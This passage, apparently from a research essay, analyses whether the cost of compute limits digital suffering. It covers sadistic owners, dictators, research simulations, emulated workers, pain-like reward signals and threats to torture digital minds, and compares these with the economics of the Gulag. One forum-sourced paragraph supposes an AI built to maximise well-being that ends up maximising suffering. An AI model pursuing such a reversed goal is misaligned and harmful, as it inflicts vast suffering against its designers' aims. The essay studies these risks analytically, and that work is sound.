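A machine's finite memory limits how much one mind could suffer, but that limit may be far beyond human experience. Fainting and shock can cut extreme pain short in animals, but a programmer could leave both out of a digital mind. Suffering may still reach a ceiling well below what the hardware would allow. If pain works by taking over a mind's attention, more computing power might add little once the pain has taken all of it. Knutsson regards it as an open question whether optimised hardware would produce a larger total from a few extreme pains or from many milder ones. If added hardware raises intensity only slowly, the largest totals would come from many victims, and the mind-year remains a fair measure.

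The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether an experience's value depends on how long it lasts by the clock or how long it feels. Mogensen notes in *Welfare and felt duration* that the difference may be enormous for digital people. The mind-year counts felt time. If clock time mattered instead, Roache's thousand-year sentence would amount to eight and a half hours of suffering, and the same amount of suffering would take less computation in slower minds. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed needs a thousandth of the computation per calendar year, so the threshold share would fall a thousandfold, before accounting for memory.

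### What happens to the threshold share

The table compares each view with the shares calculated earlier for machines at the Landauer limit, which were 8 × 10^-12 for Earth and 4 × 10^-26 for the Sun.

| View | Change in the threshold share | Does scarcity protect anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy counts in full | None | No |
| Exact copies count once | None if the runs differ; out of reach if one loop repeats | Only against exact repeats |
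| N near copies count as √N | 5 trillion times higher with one original, 5 million times with a million originals | On Earth, if there are few originals |
| The mind feels every pass of a reversible run | 2 to 58 times lower | No |
| Suffering requires, or grows with, a brain's energy use | 7,000 times higher | No |
| Flies count as in Tomasik's illustration | 10,000 times lower | No |
| Clock time counts, with minds at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000 times lower | No |
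| Machines with a clean digital layer feel nothing | No share is enough | Scarcity is irrelevant |

For the Sun, the share of computing needed to match human history would have to be about 10^22 times larger before a thousandth of all computing was too little. Among the views on which varied digital minds can still suffer, discounting near copies of a single person comes closest to raising the share that much, but it falls short by a factor of several billion.

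## Opportunity cost as a motive against pointless suffering

Physical limits allow so much digital suffering that how much occurs will depend largely on what the owners of computing power want to do with it. The argument from scarcity rests on the assumption that they will have better uses for that power than producing suffering.

The opportunity cost of using a resource one way is the value of its best alternative use. Suppose a couple store old furniture in a spare room that a lodger would rent for $600 a month. They pay nothing for the storage, but it costs them $600 a month in lost rent. If they would also have valued the room as a study at $200 a month, the cost is still $600, because they couldn't have had both the study and the lodger.

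The owner of a computer chip is in the same position. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an owner who uses one to run a miserable mind for a year gives up about $17,500 in rental income.

### Why suffering looks like a poor use of compute

The argument is strongest against gratuitous suffering, which someone causes for its own sake, as in cruelty or revenge. Suffering that serves some further purpose is a separate problem. Compute helps with nearly any goal: a company can use it to design drugs, a government to run its defences, and a teenager to play games. A mind in agony helps with almost none of these goals. So anyone who uses compute to cause suffering gives up something else they want, and they will do better to use it elsewhere.

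People who study AI risk call a goal convergent if agents with very different aims would all pursue it as a step towards those aims. Gathering resources is the usual example. In an online discussion, one participant suggested that causing suffering is an "anti-convergent goal" because it makes almost every other goal harder to reach. In the meat industry, the participant argued, animals use energy while they suffer, and suffering makes them less healthy and less productive, so producers will switch to laboratory-grown meat once it is more efficient. On this view, large-scale suffering lasts only until someone finds a better method, and rapidly improving AI would make that period short.

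The reply in that discussion accepted most of this but denied that it makes vast suffering unlikely. If several powerful AI systems shape the future, they may fail to cooperate and cause suffering that none of them would have chosen. Wars similarly happen even though they usually leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have.

The transition period may also be long enough to involve a great deal of suffering. On the rough figures used earlier, farmed animals have together already lived about four times as many years as all humans, and the better method has not yet replaced the old one.

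Participants in another forum discussion, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, argue that very few possible AI goals would lead to astronomical suffering, and that many capable people are trying to bring about a very good future while nobody powerful is trying to bring about a very bad one. One participant worries that an AI designed to maximise well-being would be similar in design to one that maximises suffering, so an attempt to build the first might produce the second. Opportunity cost would then be a motive for causing suffering, since an AI that wanted suffering would regard any other use of its compute as a waste. Another participant answers that a random reversal is surely less likely than not. That seems right, but a risk well below even odds can still be serious.

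### Why the argument proves too much

Collectors spend money on postage stamps from the 1890s, even though money helps with nearly any goal and the stamps help with almost none. They want the stamps themselves, and to get them they give up other things they could have bought.

The anti-convergence argument has the same gap. It gives a good reason to expect that agents won't cause suffering as a step towards unrelated goals, at least once they have more efficient methods. But it gives no reason to think that nobody wants suffering for its own sake, because the usefulness of compute doesn't determine what people and AI systems want.

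What we know about people is fairly encouraging. Shoppers buy factory-farmed meat because it is cheap, and hardly any of them would pay extra to make sure the animals had suffered. People who don't care about a being are mostly indifferent to its suffering rather than eager to cause it. But some people enjoy cruelty, and many more want to see wrongdoers punished. One participant in the AI hell discussion saw no realistic reason for an AI to want suffering, but thought human sadists would likely torture uploaded people for fun, running many of them at once and very fast. Another mentioned Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), in which religious fanatics torment the uploaded minds of people they consider bad. This participant found it hard to imagine other realistic motives for suffering on that scale, and thought less cruel outsiders might intervene, as they do in the novel.

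The fact that everyone wants compute is also poor evidence of good intentions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes this point about health, wealth and autonomy. People with very different worldviews agree that these are worth having, but they are useful for many different goals, so the agreement is weak evidence of shared values. The same must be true of compute. A philanthropist and a sadist would both try to get more of it, and might behave identically until they used it.

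A patient sadist would have a reason to wait. If an owner's compute doubles every year, forgoing one mind-year of suffering now makes about a thousand possible in ten years. The opportunity cost of cruelty is therefore highest while the economy is growing fast, and cruelty may be rare then. But growth must eventually slow, which lowers the return on saving. A sadist who has waited can then cause far more suffering than one who used all their resources at the start.

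Competition might remove such people first. An owner who spends 1% of their holdings on cruelty each year falls behind a rival who reinvests everything, and after 1,000 years has only a 23,000th as much. The same would happen if they spent the 1% on opera. This competition works against everything people do for enjoyment, and it stops when there is nothing left to gain by reinvesting.

### How much a taste for cruelty would buy

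A simple model shows how far opportunity cost would restrain someone who does want suffering. An agent controls C units of compute, spends x of them on suffering, and spends the rest on everything else. Each doubling of either kind of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, which is a common way to represent diminishing returns. The agent gives suffering a weight of a and everything else a weight of 1 − a, so its total satisfaction is

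a ln x + (1 − a) ln(C − x)

The agent does best when the last unit of compute is worth the same in either use:

a/x = (1 − a)/(C − x), which gives x = aC

The agent therefore devotes a fixed fraction of its compute, called its budget share, to suffering. If a, its taste for cruelty, is zero, that fraction is zero. If a is above zero, the compute it devotes to suffering grows in proportion to its total compute, C. At the agent's best choice, the opportunity cost of one more unit of suffering equals that unit's value to the agent, however high that is. Making each mind-year take ten times as much compute cuts the number of victims tenfold, but not to zero.

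In this model, scarcity limits the share of compute that goes to suffering, but not the amount. An agent that uses one thousandth of its compute to cause suffering keeps 99.9% for other things, as the argument from scarcity predicts, but if its compute grows a thousandfold, so does the suffering it causes.

The model makes the opportunity-cost argument look weaker than it may be, because it assumes that anyone with a taste for suffering would give up almost anything for the first small amount of it. Real preferences needn't be like that. Someone who wants revenge may be satisfied when one enemy has suffered enough, and someone with a mild taste for cruelty may want many other things more.

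In one model of the mild taste, each mind-year of suffering adds the same small satisfaction b, while everything else still has diminishing returns, so total satisfaction is ln(C − x) + bx. This agent spends nothing on suffering until C reaches 1/b. Beyond that point, it spends all additional compute on suffering, because other uses would add less satisfaction. In the table, compute is measured by the number of mind-years it could run in a year, and 1/b is one million.

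| Agent | Suffering if it can run 1,000 mind-years | If it can run 1 million | If it can run 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taste for cruelty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed share of one in a thousand | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Wants ten victims and no more | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mild taste, after other wants | 0 | 0 | 999 million |

Satiation can substantially limit suffering. Suppose one in every thousand of ten billion people wanted a single enemy to suffer for 1,000 years and would then be content. The total would be ten billion mind-years, or a five-hundredth of all the years humans have lived, however cheap compute became. If everyone wanted this, the total would be twice all the years humans have lived.

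The mild taste is more worrying, because an observer who watched this agent at the first two levels of wealth would conclude that it had no interest in cruelty, when it just could not yet afford to indulge it. How agents behave at present prices may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do if they were richer or prices fell.

Tomasik suggests that a civilisation with enormous computing power could simulate every variation of history it wanted to study on a tiny fraction of its machines, and would then have no scientific reason to run more. But if even a few civilisations valued such simulations for their own sake, the share of computing power used for them might not fall close to zero.

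A cheaper substitute can also keep spending on real suffering at zero. Someone who only wants to watch a victim beg may be content with a character that produces the right words and feels nothing, which would cost far less than the $40,000 an hour estimated earlier for an emulation. But the substitute wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the victim to suffer. And since nobody knows which programs can feel, the substitute might suffer too.

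### A trillionth of the Sun's power

Even a budget of one trillionth of gross world product, which is about $100 trillion a year, would be $100 a year.

A civilisation that used all the Sun's power at the Landauer limit could run about 1.3 × 10^29 minds at once. A trillionth of that is 1.3 × 10^17 minds. All humans together have lived about 5 × 10^12 years, so the time these minds would need to match human history is

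5 × 10^12 / 1.3 × 10^17 = 3.8 × 10^-5 years

or about 20 minutes. If the civilisation's machines were no more efficient than an H100 with its server and cooling, a trillionth of them would run 400 billion minds and take about 13 years.

The same share would run far fewer minds on Earth. At the Landauer limit and within the heat limit of 1,700 terawatts, it would run about 600,000, which would take eight million years to match human history. Making that many people suffer would still be terrible, but it would not be an s-risk on any ordinary timescale.

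Keeping the share below a trillionth would be hard where people can use their compute as they like. If ten billion people had equal amounts of compute, and one of them used 1% of theirs for cruelty, the share would already be a trillionth.

Tomasik uses similar reasoning to estimate the minimum share of computing power that goes to simulations of history. He multiplies the fraction of computing power held by people who value such simulations for their own sake by the fraction of that power they devote to them. He guesses that this minimum is probably not smaller than 10^-15 or 10^-20, partly because at least one of the ten billion or so people now alive would probably want accurate simulations for their own sake. If similar shares of the computing power around the Sun went to cruelty, it would match human history in two weeks at 10^-15 or in about 4,000 years at 10^-20.

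These floors are guesses about tastes, which can change. The share could be exactly zero if nobody with a lasting wish for suffering controlled any compute. Education, luck or a civilisation-wide ban on running minds privately could bring that about, but opportunity cost wouldn't.

### One ruler, many owners and private users

The price of a mind-year matters much less to a ruler who controls all the compute than to a customer who has to buy it.

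Such a ruler has nobody to pay. Running a victim means giving up only the machines' other uses, and a ruler whose palaces, armies and laboratories already have all the compute they can use gives up nothing. The ruler can't sell the surplus either, since nobody else has anything to buy it with. Suppose Earth had 1,700 terawatts of conventional chips at 100 watts per mind, enough for 1.7 × 10^13 minds, and the ruger used 1% of that capacity to punish enemies. Within 29 years, the victims would have lived as many years in total as all humans in history. If each mind took ten times as much power, this would take 290 years. Higher power use would slow the accumulation of suffering, but it would give the ruler little reason to stop.

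When many people own compute and can rent it out on a market, even idle compute has an opportunity cost. Suppose a mildly sadistic owner would pay $1 for an hour of cruelty and has an idle chip. If nobody else can use the chip, the hour costs about 10 cents in electricity, so the owner goes ahead. If a stranger would rent it for $2, the owner is better off renting it out. A good market in computing time therefore keeps people with weak tastes for cruelty from using any compute for it.

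The same market can also serve sadists. A data centre operator with no interest in cruelty will rent to anyone who pays, unless it has a rule against such use. It is therefore not much comfort that most owners of compute would never torture anyone, because how rented compute is used depends on who the customers are and how much they can spend.

If one person in a million would spend $1,000 a year on cruelty, a population of ten billion would spend $10 million a year on it.

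| Price of a mind-year | Mind-years bought per year | Time to match human history |
|---|---|---|
| $17,500, the H100 rent | 570 | 9 billion years |
| $360, after eight years of the recent trend | 28,000 | 180 million years |
| $1 | 10 million | 500,000 years |
| A quarter of a cent, for electricity alone at the Landauer limit | 4 billion | 1,250 years |

At any price likely in the next decade or two, these 10,000 people could cause dreadful suffering, but nothing on the scale of the suffering in history. The protection from high prices weakens if they spend a fixed share of incomes that grow with the economy, rather than a fixed sum. It also weakens if lower prices attract new customers. Hardly anyone would spend $17,500 to satisfy their curiosity, but plenty of people might spend $1 out of boredom or on a dare. If a tenfold fall in price brought in ten times as many customers, and each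 spent the same sum, they would buy a hundred times as many mind-years.

Private users with their own machines are the hardest case for the opportunity-cost argument. People already put characters generated by language models through gory or distressing scenes for entertainment when it costs them almost nothing, though whether this harms anyone is an open question. A home machine that draws one kilowatt costs about 10 cents an hour to run. It might run ten human-like minds with the best conventional chips, and about 350,000 at the Landauer limit. If one person in ten thousand used such a machine for cruelty, those million people would need 500,000 years with conventional chips to simulate as many years of life as humans have lived in all of history, and 14 years at the Landauer limit.

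Few people torture animals, even though they could do it in secret, so it is fair to expect that only a small minority would abuse digital minds. This is weaker evidence that the total suffering would be small, because a digital victim doesn't die, make noise or take up space, and its owner could share copies as easily as people now share illegal images. The victim might also be a mind designed to feel more pain than any human can.

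The expected share of compute used for cruelty can be the same whether one randomly chosen ruler controls all of it or everyone has an equal amount. Suppose one person in a million would use 1% of whatever compute they controlled for cruelty, and everyone else would use none. If everyone has an equal amount, the share used for cruelty is almost certainly about one in a hundred million. If one randomly chosen person controls everything, there is a one in a million chance that the share is 1%, and otherwise it is zero.

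But the outcomes are very different when the threshold is low. At the Landauer limit, a civilisation on Earth needs a share of only 8 × 10^-12 to match the suffering in human history within a million years. With dispersed control, it would almost certainly exceed that share about a thousandfold. With one ruler, it would almost certainly cause no gratuitous suffering, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it would cause a million times as much as the dispersed civilisation.

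That comparison is too favorable to the ruler, because dictators aren't a random sample of people. People who fight their way to absolute power are probably more ruthless than average, and some regimes have kept prison camps running at a loss. If one ruler in a hundred were cruel, the average share would be 10,000 times higher than under dispersed control. Concentrated control would then be worse on average, even though it would usually turn out better.

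### Where the freed compute would go

Opportunity cost also complicates attempts to prevent suffering. When an operator stops one simulation, someone usually runs something else on the same machines. If the old use contained s units of suffering per unit of compute and the new use contains r, moving X units of compute changes total suffering by X(r − s). Stopping the old use therefore reduces suffering only if r is smaller than s.

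Tomasik worries that if we live in a simulation, reducing wild-animal suffering by shrinking habitats might free computing power that the simulators would use to run more worlds like ours. In his example, each simulated Earth contains 10,000 years of wild-animal life for every year of human life, and people cut the wildlife by 90%. The computation needed for each Earth falls from 10,001 units to 1,001. If the simulators keep using the same total computation, they can run 9.991 times as many Earths. Total wild-animal life then falls only from 10,000 units to 9,991 (9.991 × 1,000), a reduction of less than 0.1%.

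Simulators with a fixed budget share always devote the same amount of compute to simulated Earths, so they run proportionally more of them when each one needs less compute. If they want only a limited number, there is much less suffering. For example, if the compute needed for each simulation halves and they run 40% more simulations, the total compute for simulated Earths falls to 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 of what it was. If nearly all of that compute goes to simulating animals, suffering also falls to about 0.7 of its previous level. Tomasik expects scientific simulators to behave more like this than simulators who value the worlds for their own sake, because an experiment needs only a limited number of runs.

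The savings may also be small. If 99% of the compute in a simulated Earth goes to weather, soil and oceans, halving the part used for living things saves only 0.5% of the total while removing half the suffering. Many other things a civilisation might compute would contain little or no feeling, so even large savings might go to something harmless.

Tomasik adds that some improvements free hardly any compute. More humane slaughter, for example, would spare simulated animals a horrific experience without noticeably reducing the compute the simulation needs. Treating digital minds better without shutting them down should generally free little compute too, so someone who persuades an operator to do this doesn't have to worry about what would have replaced them.

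Displacement seems a minor concern for gratuitous cruelty. Torture is one of the worst possible uses of compute, so nearly anything that replaces it will contain less suffering. An exception would be filling the same machines with a larger number of small, miserable minds. Displacement matters more for large projects with little suffering per unit of compute, such as simulated ecosystems, because the average use of compute might easily be as bad.

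### Rules and norms

The price of compute deters people for whom cruelty isn't worth the money. A law or social norm can also deter people who would gladly pay, and it doesn't automatically weaken as compute gets cheaper. Such rules are easiest to enforce where a few companies own the machines and can see how customers use them. Private machines are the hardest case, because full prevention might require intrusive monitoring and give a lot of power to whoever did it. Nobody could enforce a rule on a ruler who controlled all the compute, though the ruler could enforce it on everyone else.

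In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic updated its *Usage Policy* to ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", and the company can suspend users who break the rule. The ban applies only in extreme cases "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), and exempts dark fiction and the testing of models.

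## Suffering that serves someone's purpose

Opportunity cost deters people from spending compute on suffering that brings them nothing. But a laboratory, an employer or an army may gain something from suffering, or cause it as a by-product of something useful. Opportunity cost does not deter this instrumental suffering when the return is worth the price of the compute.

The owner might also get the same return from a process that feels nothing. Suppose the process that involves suffering costs A, the unfeeling one costs B, and the owner would pay w to avoid causing the suffering. The owner chooses the unfeeling process if B is less than A + w. For an owner who doesn't care, w is zero, so they reject an unfeeling process that costs even 1% more. The suffering continues until someone makes the unfeeling process cheaper or gives the owner a reason to care.

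### Simulations for research and history

A faithful simulation of human history would repeat the suffering in it. Historians and people trying to prevent disasters might still want one. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) suggests that researchers could simulate many versions of the 21st century and count how many end in nuclear war, or test a dangerous technology in a simulation before anyone builds it. Tomasik adds military planning as another possible use. Game-playing programs often choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, and a future AI system might simulate many possible wars with a rival in the same way. If accuracy required detailed minds, those minds could suffer in every simulated battle.

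Tomasik guesses that about 10^-4 of all future experience will occur in simulations of a civilisation's ancestors. The figure averages over very different futures. For example, a 0.05% chance that advanced civilisations devote 20% of their experience to such simulations gives 0.0005 × 0.2 = 10^-4, even if they run none otherwise. Tomasik then assumes that only 1% of these simulations cover planets close to space travel, because others would cover the origin of life, prehistory or the years just after a technological takeoff, so simulations of planets close to space travel would contain about 10^-6 of all future experience.

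Tomasik admits that 10^-4 is probably too high as a typical outcome, and that the true fraction could be close to 100% or below 10^-15. A reader objected that the 10^-6 figure was also much too high. If a civilisation's future contains 10^30 times as much experience as the present century, simulators who covered all of history evenly would devote almost no computation to our period. Tomasik considers a similar case in which the fraction falls to 10^-20, but replies that simulators would probably run many short simulations and take a special interest in turning points. The objection also lowers the estimate of total suffering by less than it seems to, since simulations of later ages could also contain miserable people.

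The disagreement matters most for a civilisation that stays on Earth. Suppose it could run 1.7 × 10^13 minds on efficient conventional chips, Tomasik's shares are shares of compute, and it simulates only people. With a share of 10^-4, it would take about 3,000 years to simulate as many years of life as all humans have lived so far. With 10^-6, it would take about 300,000 years, and with 10^-20 it could not run even one mind. But a civilisation using all the Sun's power at the Landauer limit could run over a billion simulated people at once, even with that smallest share.

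Many of these projects may not need minds that feel. Saad notes that developers could already build large social simulations by scaling up strategy games and adding crude models of how people think. Such models might be good enough to study trade or the spread of a disease. Researchers with limited compute have another reason to leave out detail, though Tomasik suspects it would be hard to fake a simulated person's friends convincingly without simulating them too.

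Researchers might also cause suffering without knowing it. If technical progress continues, Saad estimates about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible within a century. If they do, Saad gives a 75% chance that someone will run thousands of them, or 45% overall. Saad also gives a 40% chance that, if such simulations are feasible, people will run thousands of them without believing that the minds are conscious. Those people would have no reason to look for a painless substitute.

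Demand for research should eventually level off, but demand for war planning may not, because each side can gain by exploring more possibilities than the other.

### Digital workers at subsistence wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is willing to copy herself as long as each copy can earn enough for a life worth living. A copy needs no schooling, so it can start work at once and repay a loan for its hardware out of its wages. If even a few lawyers think this way, their copies soon drive the wage for contract law down to the lowest that any of them will accept. Most contract lawyers may then be copies of one person.

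The same process selects people who value life even when it is hard. Hanson expects the population to grow until it reaches a limit. One possible limit is subsistence, the point below which workers would produce too little to pay for even their lower standard of living. Growth could stop earlier if almost no capable worker thought copies worth making at such low wages, though selection would weaken this limit over time. Hanson does not expect workers to become as poor as possible, because families that copied themselves too freely would lose wealth in the long run. But families that spent money on "frills" that didn't improve their long-term productivity would also fall behind others.

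In a formula Hanson gave Gizmodo, an emulation's wage is the cost of running its hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If the hardware rents for $17,500 a year, and 10,000 copies share a $1 million training course that they must repeat annually, the wage is $17,600 a year plus the extra. If the rent fell to $360, the wage would fall to $460 plus the extra, so the emulation would have no more money left after paying for its hardware and training.

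Hanson argued in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of part of Bostrom's book, that poor emulations need not feel hunger, cold or sickness, and could live in surroundings that looked luxurious to us. Another participant replied that workers who cared about their surroundings would lose out to workers who thought only about their jobs. According to the discussion's summary, Bostrom left open whether emulations would be happy to work all the time. Employers would probably select people who like work, and happiness might or might not help them work harder.

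The economist Bryan Caplan was less optimistic. Writing for Econlib in 2016, he asked why owners wouldn't threaten emulations with hunger, exhaustion and pain, and carry out those threats to make them credible. Hanson had written that employers hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it is a poor way to motivate people in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, which an enslaved emulation could not do.

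In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson concedes that pain can raise output in simple, closely supervised work, but argues that most jobs for emulations would be complex and depend on judgement and motivation, which harsh control undermines. He adds in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that a search of productivity research found nothing to suggest that tortured workers do best in modern jobs. In an Econlib post (2016), Caplan similarly argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on torturing them.

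Competition would also leave little money for punishment. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* considered an emulation that earns 0.1% more than its subsistence cost. If subsistence costs $17,500 a year, the surplus is $17.50, which would pay for less than nine hours of computing. But copying makes it cheaper to instill fear, as the commenter also noticed. An owner could raise one worker under harsh punishment and then copy it, paying for the punishment once even though every copy would remember it. Caplan suggested in a further Econlib post (2016) that employers could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and use the results against all the others.

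An owner might do better with a contented worker. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, a brain emulation who does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap and a nice holiday, so her owners keep restoring her to that state. Letting her rest for eight hours a day at human speed would cost $5,800 a year in rent, while storing a saved copy of a rested Emma costs very little. She would seldom feel tired, but she would never have the holiday. It is hard to say whether such a life would be miserable, but competition seems more likely to lead to lives like this than to constant torture.

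An owner who had to pay for a worker's rest, comfort or supervision would do better still with one that felt nothing. A reader of Caplan's first post suggested keeping an emulation's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that is responsible for self-awareness and could be removed without damaging the rest. The problem might therefore last until some other kind of AI could do emulations' work for less. Hanson's scenario assumes that uploading comes first, but Bradley and Saad note that AI systems not modelled on a particular brain have advanced much faster. Such systems could take most of the jobs before anyone builds an emulation, though this would prevent the suffering only if they cannot suffer themselves.

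### Pain as a training signal

Many AI systems learn by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward, which is higher when they do better. In animals, pain helps guide learning. If an artificial system's negative rewards also felt bad, its suffering would be part of how it learned.

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) tested a signal modelled on pain in very simple agents. Each agent moved around a 49-square grid and scored a point for every step it spent on the square with food. It also used its recent good and bad experiences to estimate how likely it was to be in "pain", and this estimate lowered its reward.

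When the food stayed in one place, agents whose other rewards came only from food scored an average of 1,859 without the pain signal and 2,280 with it, out of a possible 2,500. But a better choice of other rewards worked almost as well. The best agent of any kind scored 2,291 without the signal and 2,311 with it. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, the signal helped the food-only agents even more, raising their score from 1,587 to 3,102 out of 5,000. A version modelled on chronic pain, in which the agent nearly always believed it was in pain, scored 4,143.

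Another chronic-pain agent, which also compared its rewards with its expectations, scored 4,215, while the same kind of agent with normal pain scored 3,814. The chronic-pain agent's total well-being was negative throughout its life, rising only to about zero even when it was on the food. If these well-being values corresponded to feelings, the more miserable agent would have been more useful.

They may not correspond to feelings at all. Petrowski and Gašić note that the chronic version works much like subtracting a fixed amount from every reward. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that the difference between happiness and suffering cannot depend on whether a program's numbers have minus signs. If food is worth 1 and everything else 0, an engineer can change these values to 0 and −1 without changing the best strategy for an agent with a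 fixed lifetime. For the same reason, making every reward positive may not remove any pain. A robot that still yelled for help when injured would seem to be suffering as much as before.

There may be other ways to get the benefit of pain. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) starts from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that a system suffers when it identifies with a bad state it cannot escape. The paper suggests giving the system a broader sense of self, so that it no longer identifies only with the part that receives the bad rewards. It also suggests switching off the system's self-model during routine work, while simple "sentinel" programs monitor for situations that require it. Neither proposal obviously needs much more compute, but nobody has shown that either would prevent suffering.

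Without a test for suffering, developers could not tell which of two designs that worked equally well caused less of it. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) says a general theory of happiness for such systems is essential if they matter morally, and describes its own theory as very preliminary. Tomasik worries that large AI systems might meanwhile run vast numbers of small learning programs that suffer, because profit and power would outweigh compassion.

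Training a human-like mind could also involve a lot of experience. In a story that Bradley and Saad do not present as a forecast, Emma's developers induce stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has thoughts they want to remove. They also test her by putting her through betrayal and bereavement. The last round of tests before her release takes about 10 billion subjective years. That round would cost $175 trillion at $17,500 per mind-year, so nobody could run it today. At $1 per mind-year it would cost $10 billion, which a large company could afford.

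### Threats

Someone could threaten to make digital minds suffer unless another party gives in. The threat uses compute only if the other party refuses and the person who made it then runs the suffering minds.

If success is worth $1 million and one target in ten refuses, the threat is profitable on average as long as carrying it out costs less than $9 million, because there are nine successes for every refusal. That sum would buy about 500 mind-years of suffering at $17,500 per mind-year, or nine million at $1 per mind-year. Cheap compute therefore makes a threat easier to carry out and the result worse when a target refuses.

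Once the target has refused, however, carrying out the threat brings no direct gain, and the opportunity cost is a reason not to do it. Whoever made the threat needs another motive, such as a reputation that will help with future targets, or must have set up a system in advance to carry it out automatically. There is much less reason to threaten targets who are known always to refuse.

An unfeeling program that imitated distress would cost less than a suffering mind, and the target might not be able to tell them apart. But if fakes became common, targets would stop believing them, and someone who wanted to be taken seriously would have a reason to use real minds. Better technology might end painful labour, but it would not end this problem, because the suffering gives the threat its force. Preventing theft would help, since a stolen copy of a person is an obvious hostage. Hanson expected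 uploads to fear piracy so much that they might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption.

### Will better technology remove the suffering?

Tractors and lorries replaced horses and mules, which their owners had often beaten to make them work harder. Owners wanted the work, and engines did it better, so the change did not require them to become kinder.

The same could happen with most instrumental suffering. Unfeeling software may eventually cost less than minds that need rest and can rebel, just as laboratory-grown meat may come to cost less than raising animals. Once the costs are close, even a small w is enough to cause the switch, so people would not need to care much about suffering. This is a good reason to expect suffering to eventually become less useful in research and labour.

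But technology can make things worse before it makes them better. Once farmers could add vitamin D to chicken feed, they no longer had to let the birds outside, and antibiotics allowed them to keep more birds in less space. A delay before conditions improve could also matter far more with digital minds than with animals. If a civilisation on Earth used all its efficient conventional chips to run 1.7 × 10^13 miserable workers, then in about three and a half months those workers would together live as many years as all humans have so far.

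Replacement also depends on whether people consider the substitute as good as the original. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a forum post, points out that we could already save energy by eating soybeans instead of feeding animals. People keep eating meat because they want meat, and some governments have banned meat grown from cells. Similarly, a customer who wants a historical drama with real people in it will not accept unfeeling characters as a substitute, even if they are more efficient.

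Many buyers are also indifferent to harm to others, so their w is close to zero. Bradley and Saad observe that many shoppers choose cheaper meat over meat from animals that had better lives, and they expect the same to happen with AI.

Competition can force owners who care about their digital workers to act as if they didn't. If wages are 0.1% above running costs and decent treatment adds 1% to those costs, a kind employer loses money on every worker. Bradley and Saad imagine a company defending its treatment of Emma by saying that less scrupulous rivals would otherwise reach the market first. In one of Saad's scenarios, some jurisdictions ban digital labour, investment moves to places that allow it, and the bans gradually disappear. A rule that applied to every competitor would avoid this, because nobody could undercut the others by breaking it.

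### Where scarcity helps and where it hurts

The price of compute affects the four cases differently:

| Use of suffering | When compute is expensive | When compute is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Fewer simulations, with less detailed minds | More simulations, until researchers have learned enough |
| Labour | Fewer workers, under pressure to give up rest | More workers, still poor if anyone can copy them |
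| Training | Less experience per system | Longer training and far more testing |
| Threats | Costly to carry out, but with more to gain | Easy to carry out on a large scale |

Scarce computing power restrains research and training most reliably, because every simulated year costs money and a cheaper approximation is often good enough. But a rival's progress can make an expensive simulation or a harsh training method seem worthwhile.

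Scarce hardware limits the number of digital workers but makes their lives harder, because an hour of rest uses expensive machine time that could have earned money. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the related argument that human wages could eventually fall too low to live on because land and energy are limited. Digital workers would depend on the same energy.

Scarcity can also lead to conflict. Two groups with more compute than they can use have little reason to threaten each other or simulate thousands of wars. If both need the same power supply, each gains what the other loses, and threats or military planning become more attractive even though the compute for them costs more.

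Cheaper compute would relieve these pressures only while the population of minds grew more slowly than the supply of compute. Hanson argued in the comments on *Superintelligence 18* that nobody can provide abundance for everyone without strong limits on population growth, and for digital workers that means limits on copying.

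## Forced-labour camps and prisons compared with digital confinement

Governments have confined millions of people in camps and prisons and kept accounts of the expense, while nobody has yet confined a digital mind. If cost restrains mass confinement, its effect should be visible in the history of those camps and prisons. Which costs had that effect also matters, because some of them would not exist for software.

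### What the Gulag cost

The Gulag was the branch of the Soviet interior ministry that ran the labour camps under Stalin. In June 1929 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, decided to set up new camps in remote regions to relieve overcrowded prisons and spend less on prisoners' upkeep, according to Khlevnyuk's *The Economy of the Gulag*. It planned for up to 50,000 inmates, but mass arrests of peasants followed, and by January 1930 the camps held nearly 180,000. In the early 1950s the system held about 2.5 million.

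*An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*, by Paul Gregory, opens a collection of studies based on the Soviet archives, edited by Gregory and Valery Lazarev. Soviet planners expected prisoners to produce a surplus because prisoners would receive bare subsistence and go wherever the ministry sent them, including places where free workers would have demanded high pay. Prisoners made up about 2% of the Soviet labour force but about a fifth of its construction workers.

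Guarding the Gulag's prisoners took a lot of labour. There were 107,000 guards for 1.9 million inmates in 1941, and 257,000 for 2.5 million in 1953, or about one for every ten inmates by the later date. If each guard could have done a free worker's job instead, every prisoner in 1953 had to produce a tenth of a free worker's output just to make up for the guards' lost work. Only 70 to 75% of inmates worked in production or construction in the 1940s. If the same share did in 1953, each of them had to produce about a seventh of a free worker's output to make up for the guards. The actual burden was lower, because many guards were themselves prisoners.

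The camps also had to feed people who couldn't work. Gulag officials complained that the state's subsidy did not cover the upkeep of non-working prisoners, and from 1948 the ministry repeatedly tried to get the camps funded directly from the state budget.

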